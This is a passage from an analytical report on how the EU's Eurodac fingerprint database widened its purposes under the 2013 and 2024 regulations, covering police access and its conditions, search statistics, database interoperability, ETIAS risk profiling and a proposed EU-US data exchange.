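An annex to the 2024 law, which matches each old provision with its replacement, pairs the single asylum purpose of 2013 with two points in the new list, asylum and the control of irregular immigration. This suggests that immigration control was already one of Eurodac's purposes. That is partly right, because since 2003 officials had been able to check people they found staying illegally, including those who hid their identity to avoid removal. But the check could establish only whether the person had claimed asylum elsewhere.

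In the 2024 recitals, lawmakers also softened their earlier admission that police access changed Eurodac's original purpose, and called it a "further development" instead. This is an example of what Koops worried about, a change of kind that passes for growth.

Vavoula points out that the Commission already wanted to lower Eurodac's minimum age to six in 2016, but its proposal did not include the protection of children among the database's objectives. Lawmakers added that objective later. It may well be sincere, but it was not the original reason for including six-year-olds.

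Storing new data also makes new uses possible. Lawmakers had Eurodac store names and passport scans largely because officials must establish a person's identity and obtain a travel document before deporting them. The 2013 law limited police to fingerprint searches, but the 2024 law also lets them search by name or document number, which helps when they have no fingerprint.

### The three regulations compared

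| | 2000 regulation (January 2003 to July 2015) | 2013 regulation (July 2015 to June 2026) | 2024 regulation (since 12 June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposes | One: deciding which state handles an asylum claim | Two: the same, plus police searches | Ten, by Vavoula's count |
| Minimum age | 14 | 14 | 6 |
| People recorded | Asylum applicants; irregular border crossers | The same, now including applicants for subsidiary protection, a status for people at risk of serious harm who do not qualify as refugees | Also people staying illegally, people rescued at sea, and people in resettlement or humanitarian admission schemes; from June 2029, people with temporary protection, but not under the scheme for Ukraine |
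| Data held | Fingerprints, sex, reference number, place and dates | The same, plus an operator's ID and dates of transfer or departure | Also facial image, names, nationality, date and place of birth, document details and scan, the rejection of a claim, and a security flag |
| Retention | 10 years for applicants; 2 years for border crossers | 10 years for applicants; 18 months for border crossers | 10 years for applicants; 5 years for border crossers, people staying illegally, people rescued at sea and resettled people; 3 years for some people not admitted; 1 year, renewable, for temporary protection |
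| Early erasure | On gaining EU citizenship; for border crossers, also on gaining a residence permit or leaving | The same | On gaining EU citizenship |
| Transfers to non-EU countries | The central unit may not make any, except under an agreement on responsibility for asylum claims | States and Europol may not make any either, except to non-EU countries in the Dublin system; a looser rule covers data that states exchange after a police hit | The same basic ban, with a new exception for returns |

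Eurodac's retention periods are the clearest example of how a purpose can limit a database. The 2013 law shortened storage for border crossers from two years to 18 months. Vavoula explains that the Dublin rules had by then cut a country of entry's responsibility for a claim to one year, so Eurodac no longer needed the prints for as long. In 2024 lawmakers raised the period to five years, citing the need to monitor unauthorised movements and enforce returns. They also stopped the deletion of records when people gain a residence permit. Eurodac now marks these records, keeps them for the full period and leaves them open to police searches.

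The 2024 law requires Eurodac to store the fingerprints of people staying illegally. In 2023, states sent it 447,745 sets of prints from such people, a quarter of everything it received, according to eu-LISA figures cited by Vavoula. Eurodac compared those sets but did not store them. At the same rate, the new duty would add more than two million sets in five years to a database that held 7.2 million in 2025, although some people would appear more than once.

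The return exception lets a state pass data to a non-EU country to identify someone who is staying illegally and obtain travel papers. The state that entered the record must agree, and officials must have told the person that their data may be shared this way. According to the recitals, the receiving country must not learn that the person asked for asylum.

### Old fingerprints, new uses

When police searches of Eurodac began on 20 July 2015, the database held the fingerprints of people who had applied for asylum over the previous ten years. The new law did not generally exempt these records from police searches. The old law had required officials to tell applicants the purpose of the database and who would receive their data, and at that time neither involved the police. The new law required officials to explain police access, but only when taking fingerprints, so nobody had a duty to inform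 the people already on file. The last of those records expired in July 2025.

Lawmakers did write a transitional rule for recognised refugees. Article 44 of the European Union's 2013 regulation required Eurodac to unblock their records on 20 July 2015 and mark them instead. Asylum offices could see marked records until they expired, and the police could search them for three years after the person had received protection. If Sweden had recognised a woman as a refugee in March 2014, the police could find her record until March 2017. For a man recognised in 2010, the three years had already run out, so only asylum offices could see his record again.

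The more natural reading of the 2024 law is that it took over Eurodac's old records together with the database. The law has no transitional article on stored records, and its storage periods refer to data that states record under its own provisions. But if it covered only those data, no law would now authorise the older records, and Eurodac would have had to delete millions of them on 12 June 2026.

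It is less clear whether the old limits still apply to those records. If Italy sent Eurodac a border crosser's fingerprints in February 2026, the 2013 law required their erasure in August 2027, but the new five-year period would keep them until February 2031. The new law also keeps refugees' records open to police searches until they expire. No article settles whether this reopens records already closed to police because three years had passed, although lawmakers dealt with a similar question in one sentence in 2013.

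Reusing old records is much more serious for the person concerned when the purpose is return. Suppose a man applied for asylum in Austria in 2021, when he was 20. An officer took his fingerprints and explained that they would help decide which country was responsible for his claim, and that police could search them in serious cases. Austria rejected the claim, and in September 2026 French police find him in Lyon without papers.

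They must take his fingerprints and a photograph and send them to Eurodac, which compares the prints with all the stored sets and finds the Austrian record. That record has no name, because Eurodac did not store names in 2021, but its reference number leads to his file in Austria. The French authorities can now ask Austria who he said he was and which papers he showed. With Austria's agreement, they can also pass data from the match to the country they believe he comes from, so that it will issue a travel document and they can deport him there.

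Before June 2026, France could have run the same search, but only to learn whether he had claimed asylum elsewhere. It might then have asked Austria to take him back, and Austria might have deported him using its own file. Eurodac would not have stored the French prints, and neither country could have sent Eurodac data to his country of origin for this purpose. His 2021 fingerprints can now help to remove him from Europe altogether.

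Vavoula calls this "information creep", because people may face return on the basis of fingerprints they gave before anyone told them about the new use. The 2024 law improves the information that officials must provide, but they still provide it when they take the biometric data. People already on file learn of the related changes to data sharing only when a state enters a new record about them. The man in Lyon would therefore hear about the return purpose from the officers who were about to use his data for it.

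The law obliged him to give his fingerprints in 2021, and the arguments for the change do not alter the terms on which he gave them. A defender can say that he has no right to stay, that an asylum office has already examined his claim, and that faster identification could shorten his detention, which lawmakers gave as one of their aims. These points may all be true, and they would justify telling new applicants plainly that their prints may be used for returns. Lawmakers could have respected the earlier terms by keeping existing records out of return searches until they expired. Eurodac already separated categories of records for the Greek beach case, so this kind of restriction would have been familiar. It would have made the database less useful for returns for up to ten years, and lawmakers did not provide for it.

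### The launch

The new Eurodac went live on 12 June 2026, together with the rest of the EU's new asylum and migration laws. A technical fault during a scheduled update disrupted service for several member states on the first day, according to Biometric Update's *EU rolls out new Eurodac system with facial biometrics, interoperability*. EU spokesperson Marcus Lammert called such problems normal and said that states were connecting gradually. Some governments were reportedly unprepared for the wider package of laws. eu-LISA has published monthly statistics since the launch, but judging the new purposes will take longer, and the Commission's first overall evaluation is not due until June 2029.

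States now have to send Eurodac a facial image with each person's fingerprints, but the European Union's 2024 regulation postpones automated searches by face. Until Eurodac has the software, it stores the image and sends it along when the fingerprints match, so that an official can look at it. eu-LISA has until June 2027 to study whether face matching would be reliable enough, including for children, and the software must follow within a year of that study. Border guards and asylum officers are therefore already photographing people as young as six for searches whose accuracy eu-LISA still has to assess.

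## Conditions on police access and what the search records show

From July 2015 to June 2026, police could search Eurodac only under the conditions in the 2013 law. eu-LISA has published the number of police searches each year, but it is hard to say whether the conditions explain those numbers.

### The procedure under the 2013 law

The European Union's 2013 regulation set conditions that police had to meet before comparing a suspect's fingerprints with Eurodac. Suppose, for example, that Austrian police arrested a man in 2024 on suspicion of attempted murder. He had no papers and refused to give his name, and the detective thought he might once have asked for asylum.

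1. Her unit had to be on a national list. Each state designated authorities that dealt with terrorism and other serious crime, and listed the units within them that could request searches. It could not designate an agency or unit that worked exclusively on national security intelligence.
2. She had to search elsewhere first: in Austria's own fingerprint database, then in other states' police databases under the Prüm law, then in the visa database if its access rules allowed. She could leave out a country if she had good grounds to expect nothing there, for example because the case had no link to it, but she had to state those grounds. If one of these searches identified the man, she could not go on to Eurodac.
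3. She had to write a reasoned request. It had to show "an overriding public security concern" that made the search proportionate, and a need for it in this specific case. She also needed reasonable grounds to think that it would contribute substantially to the investigation, such as a substantiated suspicion that the man belonged to one of the groups Eurodac covers.
4. A separate verifying authority checked every condition. Only this authority could pass the request to the country's single access point to Eurodac.
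5. Eurodac compared the prints, and a fingerprint expert in Austria checked the result. A hit gave the detective the country that had recorded the man, the place and date, and a reference number. She then had to ask that country who he was.
6. She could use the answer only in this investigation. The police had to erase it after a month unless the case still required it.

When police needed to avert an imminent danger, the verifying authority could send the prints immediately and check the conditions afterwards. If it then found the search unjustified, everyone who had received the data had to erase them. Europol followed a similar procedure with its own verifying unit. The only other systems it had to try were those it could already use, but it could process a result only with permission from the state that had entered the record.

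The rules required police to have a specific case and explicitly banned systematic comparisons. Austrian police, for instance, could not run everyone they arrested in a month through Eurodac to look for matches.

The verifying authority could belong to the same police force as the detective, as long as it took no instructions from her unit about the outcome. Its independence therefore depended largely on how each force organised itself. Lawmakers meant the requirement of reasonable grounds to spare asylum seekers from speculative searches, but in practice officers had to explain why they thought an unidentified person was an asylum seeker. If all they had was a fingerprint, they might have little to go on except the location of the crime or a witness's remark about an accent.

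The log of every search recorded the type of crime, the time, the officer responsible and any reasons for skipping another country's database. An independent body in each state had to audit a sample of requests every year. The best evidence on how the conditions worked is therefore in national files.

### Blocked records

One safeguard operated inside the central system and did not depend on anyone's assessment of a request. When a state recognised someone as a refugee or granted subsidiary protection, it marked that person's record, and Eurodac notified other states that held a matching record so that they could mark theirs. Police could search a marked record for three years, after which Eurodac blocked it automatically. If police searched for that person later, they received the same negative answer as for someone Eurodac had never recorded. If the state later ended the person's protection,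 it had to unblock the record.

eu-LISA's *Eurodac Annual Statistics 2025* puts the number of blocked records at 1,626,241 at the end of 2025, more than a fifth of everything Eurodac held. Germany had entered nearly half of them. The number had grown quickly, from 1,250,390 in 2023 and 1,398,182 in 2024, according to eu-LISA's *Eurodac Annual Report 2024*. Police could not normally search records from Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland either, because the rules on police access do not apply to those countries. Without those records and the blocked ones, about 6.1 million of the 7.7 million records in Eurodac at the end of 2024 were open to police.

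Blocking was automatic, but states had to mark the records first, and some hardly ever did. In 2025 France marked 44,762 records after granting protection. Italy, which sent Eurodac more asylum applicants' fingerprints than France that year, marked 39. The Netherlands and Portugal marked none. Belgium marked 16 in 2024 and 26,423 in 2025, which suggests it was working through a backlog. These counts exclude records that a state marked because another state had already done so.

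Italy is unlikely to have granted protection to only 39 people. If a state did not mark a refugee's record, Eurodac did not block it, and police could find that person for the full ten years. Late marking may have mattered too, because the law counted the three years from the grant of protection, while eu-LISA describes them as running from the marking. The safeguard worked well for refugees whose countries kept their records up to date, but refugees probably did not know whether theirs did.

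### Searches and hits

The table shows eu-LISA's counts of Eurodac searches by national police and Europol. The last column compares these searches with all the fingerprint sets that authorities sent to the system, including those from asylum applicants.

| Year | Searches by national police | Searches by Europol | Both as a share of all sets sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 (from 20 July) | 95 | 0 | under 0.01% |
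| 2016 | 326 | 0 | 0.02% |
| 2017 | 550 | 114 | 0.07% |
| 2018 | 296 | 10 | 0.03% |
| 2019 | 449 | 0 | 0.05% |
| 2020 | 206 | 2 | 0.03% |
| 2021 | 446 | 20 | 0.05% |
| 2022 | 1,491 | 53 | 0.10% |
| 2023 | 1,592 | 517 | 0.12% |
| 2024 | 858 | 1,129 | 0.14% |
| 2025 | 362 | 741 | 0.10% |

Police and Europol together made 9,257 searches in ten and a half years. Asylum and immigration authorities sent about 13.6 million sets of fingerprints from 2015 to 2025. National police accounted for only 0.03% of the traffic in 2025, because Europol made two thirds of the police and Europol searches that year.

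These shares show that police use did not overwhelm the asylum system, but they are weak evidence of whether police used Eurodac sparingly. Judging that would require comparing the number of searches with the number of serious crimes in which police had a fingerprint they could not identify. If there were only a thousand such cases a year, a thousand searches would mean that police searched Eurodac at every opportunity.

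The totals also depend heavily on a few users. Germany made 761 of the 858 national searches in 2024 and 209 of the 362 in 2025. Other countries' searches rose from 97 to 153, so Germany accounted for the entire fall in the total.

National police obtained 57 hits in 2024 and 35 in 2025. A hit is a matching record, and one search can produce several hits because a person who has applied for asylum in several countries has several records. Dividing the 35 hits in 2025 by that year's 362 searches therefore does not give the share of searches that succeeded. Hungary got 16 hits from six searches in 2025, all on records that other countries had entered, including Austria, Croatia, France and Italy.

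Most of the searches could not have added to the hit count, because Eurodac returns a hit or no hit only when police submit a full set of a person's fingerprints. For a crime scene mark, it returns a list of the closest candidates for an expert to examine. Only 73 of the 858 national searches in 2024 used full sets, and only 133 of the 362 in 2025. The 57 hits in 2024 come to 7% when divided by all searches that year and 78% when divided by those with full sets, but neither figure is a success rate.

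Even a true hit may not help solve a case, because the person may turn out to be a witness or to have nothing to do with it. The tables for 2024 and 2025 do not include the number of hits for Europol, although Article 8 of the 2013 law required eu-LISA to compile it.

### Why police searched so rarely

Police may have searched Eurodac rarely because the conditions in the 2013 law worked. Immigration authorities' use of the same database gives this some support. In 2025 they sent 283,879 sets of prints from people they had found staying illegally, nearly 800 times the number of national police searches. They did not need a verifying authority or earlier searches elsewhere. These checks were optional under the 2013 law, but 30 of the 31 countries in Eurodac made them. However, immigration authorities also deal with far more people whose asylum history matters to their work than murder detectives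 do.

The conditions on police access cannot explain why the number of searches changed so much, because the same law applied throughout. National searches rose from 206 in 2020 to 1,592 in 2023, then fell to 362 in 2025. Europol made no searches in 2019 and more than a thousand in 2024. The conditions may still have stopped many unsuitable requests each year.

Low participation explains more of the pattern. Police in ten countries searched Eurodac in 2024 and police in nine did so in 2025, out of at most 27 countries covered by the police rules. Police in Italy and Spain made no searches in either year, although the two countries had entered nearly 1.8 million of the records. Some countries may have been unable to search Eurodac, because a recital to the 2013 law barred a state from doing so until it had set up fingerprint exchange under Prüm.

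Even full participation would not have made police major users. If all 27 countries had searched as often as Germany did in 2024, a very generous assumption, police would have made about 20,500 searches, or roughly 1.5% of the traffic. A country might have stayed out because it lacked the technical link, because its police found the procedure too burdensome, or because its police did not expect to find anything.

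The last of these reasons suggests that the data may have been of little use. The 2013 law let states also keep the fingerprints they sent to Eurodac in their own databases. Where national law let police search those databases, Eurodac could add only people recorded by other countries, and police may have been able to find some of them through Prüm. The hits are consistent with this, since 34 of the 35 in 2025 were on other countries' records. Poland's police searched 19 times in 2024 and not at all in 2025, perhaps because they were disappointed or because no suitable case came up. But Germany's police and Europol kept searching, and it seems unlikely that they would have made hundreds of searches a year if they got nothing from them.

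Better records could separate these explanations:

- To find out whether the conditions held searches down, one would need the number of requests that verifying authorities refused, and the number of cases in which an earlier search had already identified the person.
- For participation, one would need to know which countries had a verifying authority and a working Prüm link in each year.
- For usefulness, the important figures are how many people police identified through Eurodac, separately for full prints and crime-scene marks, and how often this moved an investigation forward.

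The 2024 law requires each state and Europol to report every two years the number of requests, the grounds for suspicion, and the number and type of cases that ended in an identification. It does not require them to report refusals, except in urgent cases where the verifying authority later found that there had been no urgency. If states count requests when officers submit them, the number of refusals could still be worked out by comparing those counts with eu-LISA's, which include only the searches that reach Eurodac.

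Until such figures are public, the low numbers are equally consistent with police restraint and with the EDPS's 2012 objection that nobody had shown police needed access. The variation between countries and years suggests that each force's habits and expectations mattered at least as much as the legal conditions.

### What the 2024 law loosened

The European Union's 2024 regulation keeps much of the old procedure. The Austrian detective must still belong to a listed unit, write a reasoned request, show an overriding security concern and satisfy a separate verifying authority. But Articles 5, 31 and 33 relax important conditions.

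Article 5 no longer contains the sentence that excluded units working only on national security intelligence. Vavoula concludes that states can now designate intelligence services. This is not explicit in Article 5, and a designated authority must still be responsible for preventing, detecting or investigating terrorism or other serious crime. An intelligence service with a legal duty to prevent terrorism would presumably qualify. Whether a service that only gathers information for the government qualifies may depend on how national law describes its job.

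Under Article 33, a hit in an earlier search no longer prevents police from searching Eurodac. Vavoula describes the earlier searches as "side-lined", which is accurate, though they have not been abolished. If Prüm identifies the man in Austria, the detective can now search Eurodac to see whether he gave another name elsewhere. Searching the visa database is now optional, and she can do it at the same time.

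Police can skip the earlier checks and go straight to Eurodac only if they first consult the common identity repository, a store of identity data that several EU databases share, and it indicates that Eurodac has a record of the person. Vavoula sees this new route as the main reason for the change. It could easily become the usual route because it spares officers the separate searches.

Europol now faces a stricter rule on this point than local police investigating a murder. Article 34 still requires that its searches of the other systems available to it have failed to identify the person.

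The article on police access also no longer explicitly bans systematic comparisons. The 2013 version required the search to be necessary in a specific case and added the ban in brackets. The new version requires a need "in a specific case including specific persons". This probably still excludes bulk searches, since an officer who runs a month's arrests through Eurodac has no specific person in mind. But an auditor who objects to a doubtful batch of searches can no longer cite an explicit ban and has to argue from the meaning of "specific".

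Article 31 ends the blocking of refugees' records, so they stay open to police until Eurodac erases them. It is unsettled whether this also reopens the records already blocked, which number about 1.6 million according to the 2025 figure.

Police may also learn more from a hit than before. The 2013 law barred Eurodac from sending them the mark showing that a person had received protection. Under Article 27 of the text that the Council of the EU issued before publication, which now governs police searches, Eurodac sends the mark with a hit "where appropriate". This could help a refugee, because a detective who knows about the protection has a strong reason not to contact the person's home government. But a police file may also then record the protection status of someone whom the investigation later clears.

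The lawmakers' point about suspects with several identities is a reasonable argument for letting police keep searching after an earlier search has produced a name, but a much weaker one for ending blocking. Recital 36 also mentions terrorists and radicalised people who might be in Eurodac, but Article 31 opens refugees' records to police for every listed serious crime, including fraud.

The 2024 law keeps the stated purpose of police searches but weakens the limits on them, which makes it a clear case of safeguard rollback in Naarttijärvi's sense.

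The new rules could in principle help test the three explanations for the low numbers. If the old conditions had been holding police back, searches should now rise in countries that already made them. If the obstacle was that few countries took part, new countries should appear in the tables, and if the data were of little use, not much should change. But lawmakers changed many other things on the same day, including what data Eurodac stores, how long it keeps them and whether police can search by name. eu-LISA also planned to have the full direct connection between national systems and Eurodac ready only on 12 December 2026. The counts for the first six months may therefore reflect each country's progress in connecting to Eurodac as much as police demand for searches.

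## Linking the databases and sharing them abroad

Lawmakers also extended the uses of border databases other than Eurodac. They let the police search the visa and entry databases, made the Schengen Information System (SIS) searchable by fingerprint, and in 2019 decided to connect all of these systems. The European Commission has since negotiated an agreement that would let United States authorities search databases run by the member states.

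### How the other databases widened

The Council set up the Visa Information System (VIS) in 2004 so that states could exchange visa data. In June 2008, more than three years before VIS opened, it adopted Decision 2008/633, which gave police forces and Europol access in cases of terrorism and other serious crime. An officer needed a specific case and reasonable grounds to expect that VIS would contribute substantially to it. Unlike the later Eurodac law, the decision did not make officers search other databases first. Police access took effect in September 2013. A 2021 reform lowers the age for fingerprinting visa applicants from 12 to six, though most of the reform will apply only once eu-LISA has rebuilt the system.

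SIS began in 1995 as a list that officers searched by name or number plate. From 2013 states could attach fingerprints to an alert, but officers could use them only to confirm the identity of someone they had already found by name. A 2006 law allowed officers to search the whole database by fingerprint once the Commission had reported that the technology was ready. These searches started in March 2018, more than 11 years after lawmakers had approved them.

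Since March 2023, states have also had to enter their return decisions in SIS. These decisions order people without a right to stay to leave. SIS had always been used for immigration control, since it listed foreigners whom a state had banned from entering. But by the end of 2025 it held about 819,000 return decisions, roughly two fifths of all its alerts on people.

eu-LISA counted 17.7 billion searches of SIS in 2025, 18% more than in 2024, and 365,068 hits on alerts that another country had entered, 8% fewer. That is about one hit in 48,000 searches. The rate is so low partly because number plate cameras and systems that process passenger lists made more than 12 billion of the searches. Only about 13 million searches used biometric data.

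Lawmakers planned police access to the Entry/Exit System (EES) from the start. The Commission's first proposal, in 2013, would have postponed the decision on police access until there were two years of experience with the system. Its second proposal, in 2016, dropped the wait, and the 2017 EES regulation lists the fight against terrorism and serious crime among the system's purposes. By contrast, police could not search Eurodac until more than 12 years after it opened, or VIS until nearly two years after it opened. Because lawmakers did not add the purpose to the EES later, police searches there are not purpose drift on the definition used here, though travellers whose records are searched may not see much difference.

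### One search through four components

Regulations 2019/817 and 2019/818 set out how the EU will link the databases. The first covers borders and visas, and the second covers police cooperation, asylum and criminal records. Their wording is almost the same, but lawmakers needed two regulations because some countries cooperate in only some of these areas.

The regulations create four main components, which are easiest to understand by following one search. Suppose all four are running when a woman from Kosovo lands in Vienna. She applied for a visa in 2023, before Kosovo's citizens could travel without one, and has since married and taken her husband's surname. The border guard scans her new passport, photographs her face and takes four fingerprints for the EES.

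1. The European search portal sends her details to every database the guard may search, and to Europol's and Interpol's data. The guard gets one combined reply that shows which database each result came from. It leaves out any database that is closed to border guards.
2. The shared biometric matching service turns her photograph and fingerprints into templates and compares them with the templates from the linked databases. Her fingerprints match the visa application of 2023.
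3. The common identity repository holds the names, passport details, photographs and fingerprints of people recorded in the EES, VIS, Eurodac, the travel authorisation system ETIAS and the criminal records index ECRIS-TCN. It groups them into one file per person and labels each item with the database it belongs to. SIS keeps its identity data separately.
4. The multiple-identity detector compares her new record with the repository and SIS. It finds the same fingerprints under two surnames and creates a yellow link, which means that an official has to check. Her marriage explains the difference, so the guard turns the link white. If she had been using a false identity, the guard would have made it red. A green link records that two people with similar details are different people.

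The last step could help her, because a white link spares her the same questions on later trips. It could also harm her if the software wrongly matches her with a stranger, because a yellow link gives a busy guard a reason to suspect her.

At the end of 2025, only the shared matching service was working. eu-LISA had finished integrating the portal and the repository and had begun testing them with the systems due to start in 2026. Since then, it does not seem to have announced the launch of either one, or of the detector. The shared matching service is therefore the only component certainly in use in late 2026, and the woman from Kosovo could not yet receive a link of any colour.

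### What the police get from the repository

Article 20 lets police search the repository during ordinary identity checks if national law allows it. An officer takes the person's fingerprints on the spot and runs the search with the person present. If the person has a file, the officer sees their identity and travel document details, but not which database these came from. An officer may do this when the person has no credible document, when the officer doubts the document or the name given, or when the person cannot or will not cooperate. Police may not search the fingerprints of a child under 12 unless this is in the child's best interests.

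Under Article 20, police do not have to suspect a person of any crime to check their identity. National law must state the precise purpose of these checks, but it may choose any purpose within two very broad aims, combating illegal immigration and maintaining security. Each country can decide not to use Article 20. A separate paragraph of the article lets police identify injured or dead people after a disaster or an attack.

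Under Article 22, a detective with reasonable grounds in a specific case of terrorism or other serious crime can check whether the repository holds anything on a person. The search shows only which databases have a matching record. To see the record itself, the detective has to request access under that database's own rules.

This check does more than report a hit or no hit. The name of the database can itself be revealing, as with any hit in Eurodac. A detective who gets a match is also expected to request full access, and Article 22 obliges her to record why if she does not. The older rules required a justification only for access.

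### Does linking add a purpose?

When the Commission proposed the two regulations in December 2017, it presented linking as a better use of what the EU already had. Its argument can be set out like this:

1. The components hold only data that the linked databases already collect.
2. They do not change access rights, so no official can see more than before.
3. Every one of these databases already has to identify people correctly, and linking helps it do so.
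4. A tool that brings no new data, no new access and no new aim brings no new purpose.
5. So linking adds no purpose.

The claim about data is mostly true. The fingerprints in the repository are the ones that consulates and border guards take anyway, but the links are new. A red link records an official's finding that somebody has used a false identity, and officials using any linked database that holds the person's data may act on it. In an April 2018 opinion, the EDPS also objected that the repository would be a new central database of millions of people, whose data a single breach could expose.

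The claim that there is no new access is true for the guard in Vienna, who sees only what she could already have looked up, but not for the officer in Marseille. Before 2019, the officer had no right to consult the visa database to identify a man on the street. The Commission can reply that Article 20 shows her only his identity and not his visa file. That is a real limit, but she still has some access that she lacked before.

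Article 22 is harder to judge. The EDPS wanted police to search national databases and those of other member states before they could consult the repository, much as the 2013 Eurodac law had required. Lawmakers included the condition of reasonable grounds but left out the earlier searches. The check can prevent pointless searches, because a detective who learns that only VIS holds a record has no reason to search the EES and Eurodac as well. But she also learns whether a database holds a record on the person before she has met that database's own conditions for access.

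The claim about identification depends on using that word in two senses. A consulate identifies a visa applicant to decide on the visa, and the fingerprints in VIS were collected for that purpose. The officer in Marseille wants to identify a man for a different purpose, to keep order or enforce immigration law.

The regulations are the best evidence against the argument. They amended the law on VIS to state that, by storing data in the repository, VIS also contributes to identifying people under Article 20. The 2024 Eurodac law lists this as a separate purpose. Lawmakers would hardly have needed to add this purpose to the founding laws if those laws had already included it.

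Vavoula criticised the regulations in a 2020 article for disregarding purpose limitation. The legal scholar Evelien Brouwer stressed in the same year that data protection rights do not depend on nationality. This matters for Article 20 because the repository holds almost only non-EU nationals. A French citizen without papers will not be in it, so police have a reason to fingerprint only people who look foreign to them. The regulations require states to take account of the need to avoid discrimination but do not specify how.

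The EDPS proposed that police be allowed to search the repository for security reasons only where they can search a comparable national register of citizens or residents for the same reasons and on equivalent terms. Lawmakers did not adopt this test. When police can search both, a foreigner they stop is treated like his neighbours, and a quick search may even spare him some hours at a police station. Otherwise, Article 20 gives police a power over foreigners that they do not have over citizens.

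The Commission's argument therefore holds for the portal and the matching service, as long as officials stay within their existing access rights, but not for the repository. The Commission's main concern was that people might appear in different databases under different names, and the detector addresses that without any street checks. The EDPS accepted that fighting identity fraud was legitimate but asked for better evidence of how common it was. Even good evidence that it was common would support the detector far more than it would support Article 20.

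### ETIAS: other people's records as a risk profile

ETIAS, which will screen travellers who do not need a visa, will use stored data in a way that is harder to recognise as reuse, because nobody has to look up an individual's old record. Its software will check each application against the databases and apply screening rules, defined in Article 33 of the 2018 ETIAS regulation as "an algorithm enabling profiling".

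The rules start from statistics. The EES shows which groups of travellers overstay or are turned away at the border unusually often, and ETIAS will show which groups are refused permission to travel. Statisticians can also look for correlations between overstaying and answers on the application form. Member states may add their own evidence about security risks and overstaying, and health bodies may add information about epidemics. The Commission uses these sources to define the risks, and a central unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, then translates them into indicators that combine an age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education and type of job.

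Suppose the statistics show unusually frequent overstays among men aged 18 to 25 from a certain city who work in catering and have no higher education. A 22-year-old cook from that city, who has never left his country, applies to visit his sister in Lisbon. The software reports a hit, and his application goes to an official in a national ETIAS unit, who has to assess him individually and may not refuse him automatically because of the hit. He still waits longer than other applicants, and under more suspicion, because strangers with a similar profile overstayed.

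The regulation bans indicators based solely on age or sex, and any based on information that reveals race, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or several other characteristics. Nationality and city of residence are allowed, although in many places they are closely linked to ethnic origin. Two boards, one specialising in fundamental rights, will advise on the indicators.

Purpose limitation restricts what officials may do with the cook's data, but it gives him very little help because he gave that data to ETIAS for exactly this screening. The travellers who overstayed cannot complain much either, because only totals left the EES, and the GDPR treats statistics as compatible with almost any original purpose. Under recital 162 of the GDPR, however, this assumes that nobody will use the results to support decisions about particular people. ETIAS will use them for such decisions, and may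 lawfully do so because its own regulation provides for it.

Using refusals as an input can also make some of the statistics self-confirming. In a hypothetical example, a careful official would refuse 1% of applicants in each of two groups of 10,000. If the software flags everyone in one group, officials examine them all and refuse 100. If it flags nobody in the other and officials examine a random 5%, they refuse about five. The flagged group then appears 20 times as risky, although the groups are identical. Overstays are a better input because the EES calculates them from entry and exit records, so they don't depend on how closely an official looked.

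ETIAS has no opening date, so the rules have not yet affected anyone. The AI Act also gives the EU's large border systems a long transition period. The 2021 reform of VIS extends similar indicators to visa applicants.

### American searches of national databases

European governments have also agreed to let other countries search their data. In 2009 the United States made visa-free travel conditional on agreements that let both sides check fingerprints and DNA in criminal investigations, with hit/no-hit answers. In 2022 it added another condition, an Enhanced Border Security Partnership that would let its authorities search partner countries' databases to screen travellers. Lund and Berthélémy (2026), who analysed a draft of the EU's agreement for the campaign network EDRi, point out that these searches need no connection to a criminal investigation. National police records would therefore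 have a new use.

The Council authorised negotiations with the United States in December 2025. Its mandate ruled out exchanges from the EU's own databases, according to Statewatch's *EU-US data exchange proposal in conflict with EU laws*. On 10 September 2026 the Commission asked the Council to approve signing the resulting agreement. The Brussels Times' *EU proposes border security deal with US as visa waiver conditions loom* (2026) reports that the agreement would set general rules, and each member state would then conclude its own agreement with the United States.

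The draft of April 2026 shows how a search would work. Suppose a Tunisian engineer living in Lyon applies for an American visa.

1. American officials need a "reason to believe" that she poses a genuine risk to public security or public order. It can be a sign of identity fraud, or something as general as a pattern in travel data.
2. They send her name, her document details or her fingerprints to the French databases that the bilateral agreement lists.
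3. If there is a match, France confirms it in near real time, and adds her photograph and details such as her date of birth where it has them. Under Prüm, a German officer would at this stage get only the confirmation.
4. If the bilateral agreement allows it, France also reports any indications that she is a risk. When she is already at the American border this must again happen in near real time, which leaves hardly any chance for a French official to review the answer.
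5. France can send further information only after a person has assessed the request.

The engineer would need a visa in any case. France would open her data to keep visa-free travel for its own citizens, which is why Lund and Berthélémy say that such people's data become a bargaining chip.

The exclusion of EU databases is a weaker limit than it looks, because the ban on transfers in the 2024 Eurodac law covers only data held in Eurodac. Lund and Berthélémy warn that if a national immigration system holds a copy of the data, the United States could obtain it from there. This problem will grow as EU and national systems become more connected. Jacob (2025), in *Managing migration through data*, expects linking to make Eurodac more central to border control and returns, and national offices will have more of its data to copy.

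The draft also defines which later uses are compatible with the original one. American police could use the data in any criminal investigation, so purpose limitation would restrict them very little. Immigration officials could use the data for matters linked to the facts of a travel application or border check. The draft sets no maximum storage period, and according to Lund and Berthélémy, the US Department of Homeland Security could keep the data for up to 75 years. The draft also omits political opinions from the grounds on which officials may not discriminate when selecting travellers for a search.

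The department's own database has a history much like Eurodac's. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Border Surveillance and Biometrics*, it began collecting biometric data in 1994 to keep records of people who had entered without permission. After the September 2001 attacks it started recording everyone who entered the country, and police and counterterrorism officials use the data too. It now holds up to 320 million identities. A European state agreeing to a narrow use today has to consider how this database has grown as well as the wording of the agreement.

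The Commission responds that the agreement contains data protection safeguards in line with EU law and the Charter. The exchange is reciprocal, so European border guards could check travellers against American data, and the draft caps how many people each side may screen. The EDPS (2025) accepted border security as a legitimate aim but stressed that the exchange would seriously interfere with fundamental rights. Lund and Berthélémy's objections concern the April draft, but Statewatch's *Latest EU-US data exchange draft shows EU still submitting to US demands* (2026) found no major changes in the next version. If the final text is similar, the objection about speed is probably the strongest, because France cannot use its right to refuse a request after its computer has replied to it.

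*The Hague wants a kill switch for EU police data-sharing* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 9 October that the Netherlands wants to be able to end police data-sharing with trusted non-EU countries, including candidates for EU membership, after a "radical change of regime". The April draft of the American agreement allows suspension, but only after a reasonable period of consultation has failed to settle the matter. A faster exit would work better where a partner has to send a query each time, because cutting the connection stops it from obtaining more data. It would not recover data the partner has already received, which could outlast many changes of government if kept for 75 years.

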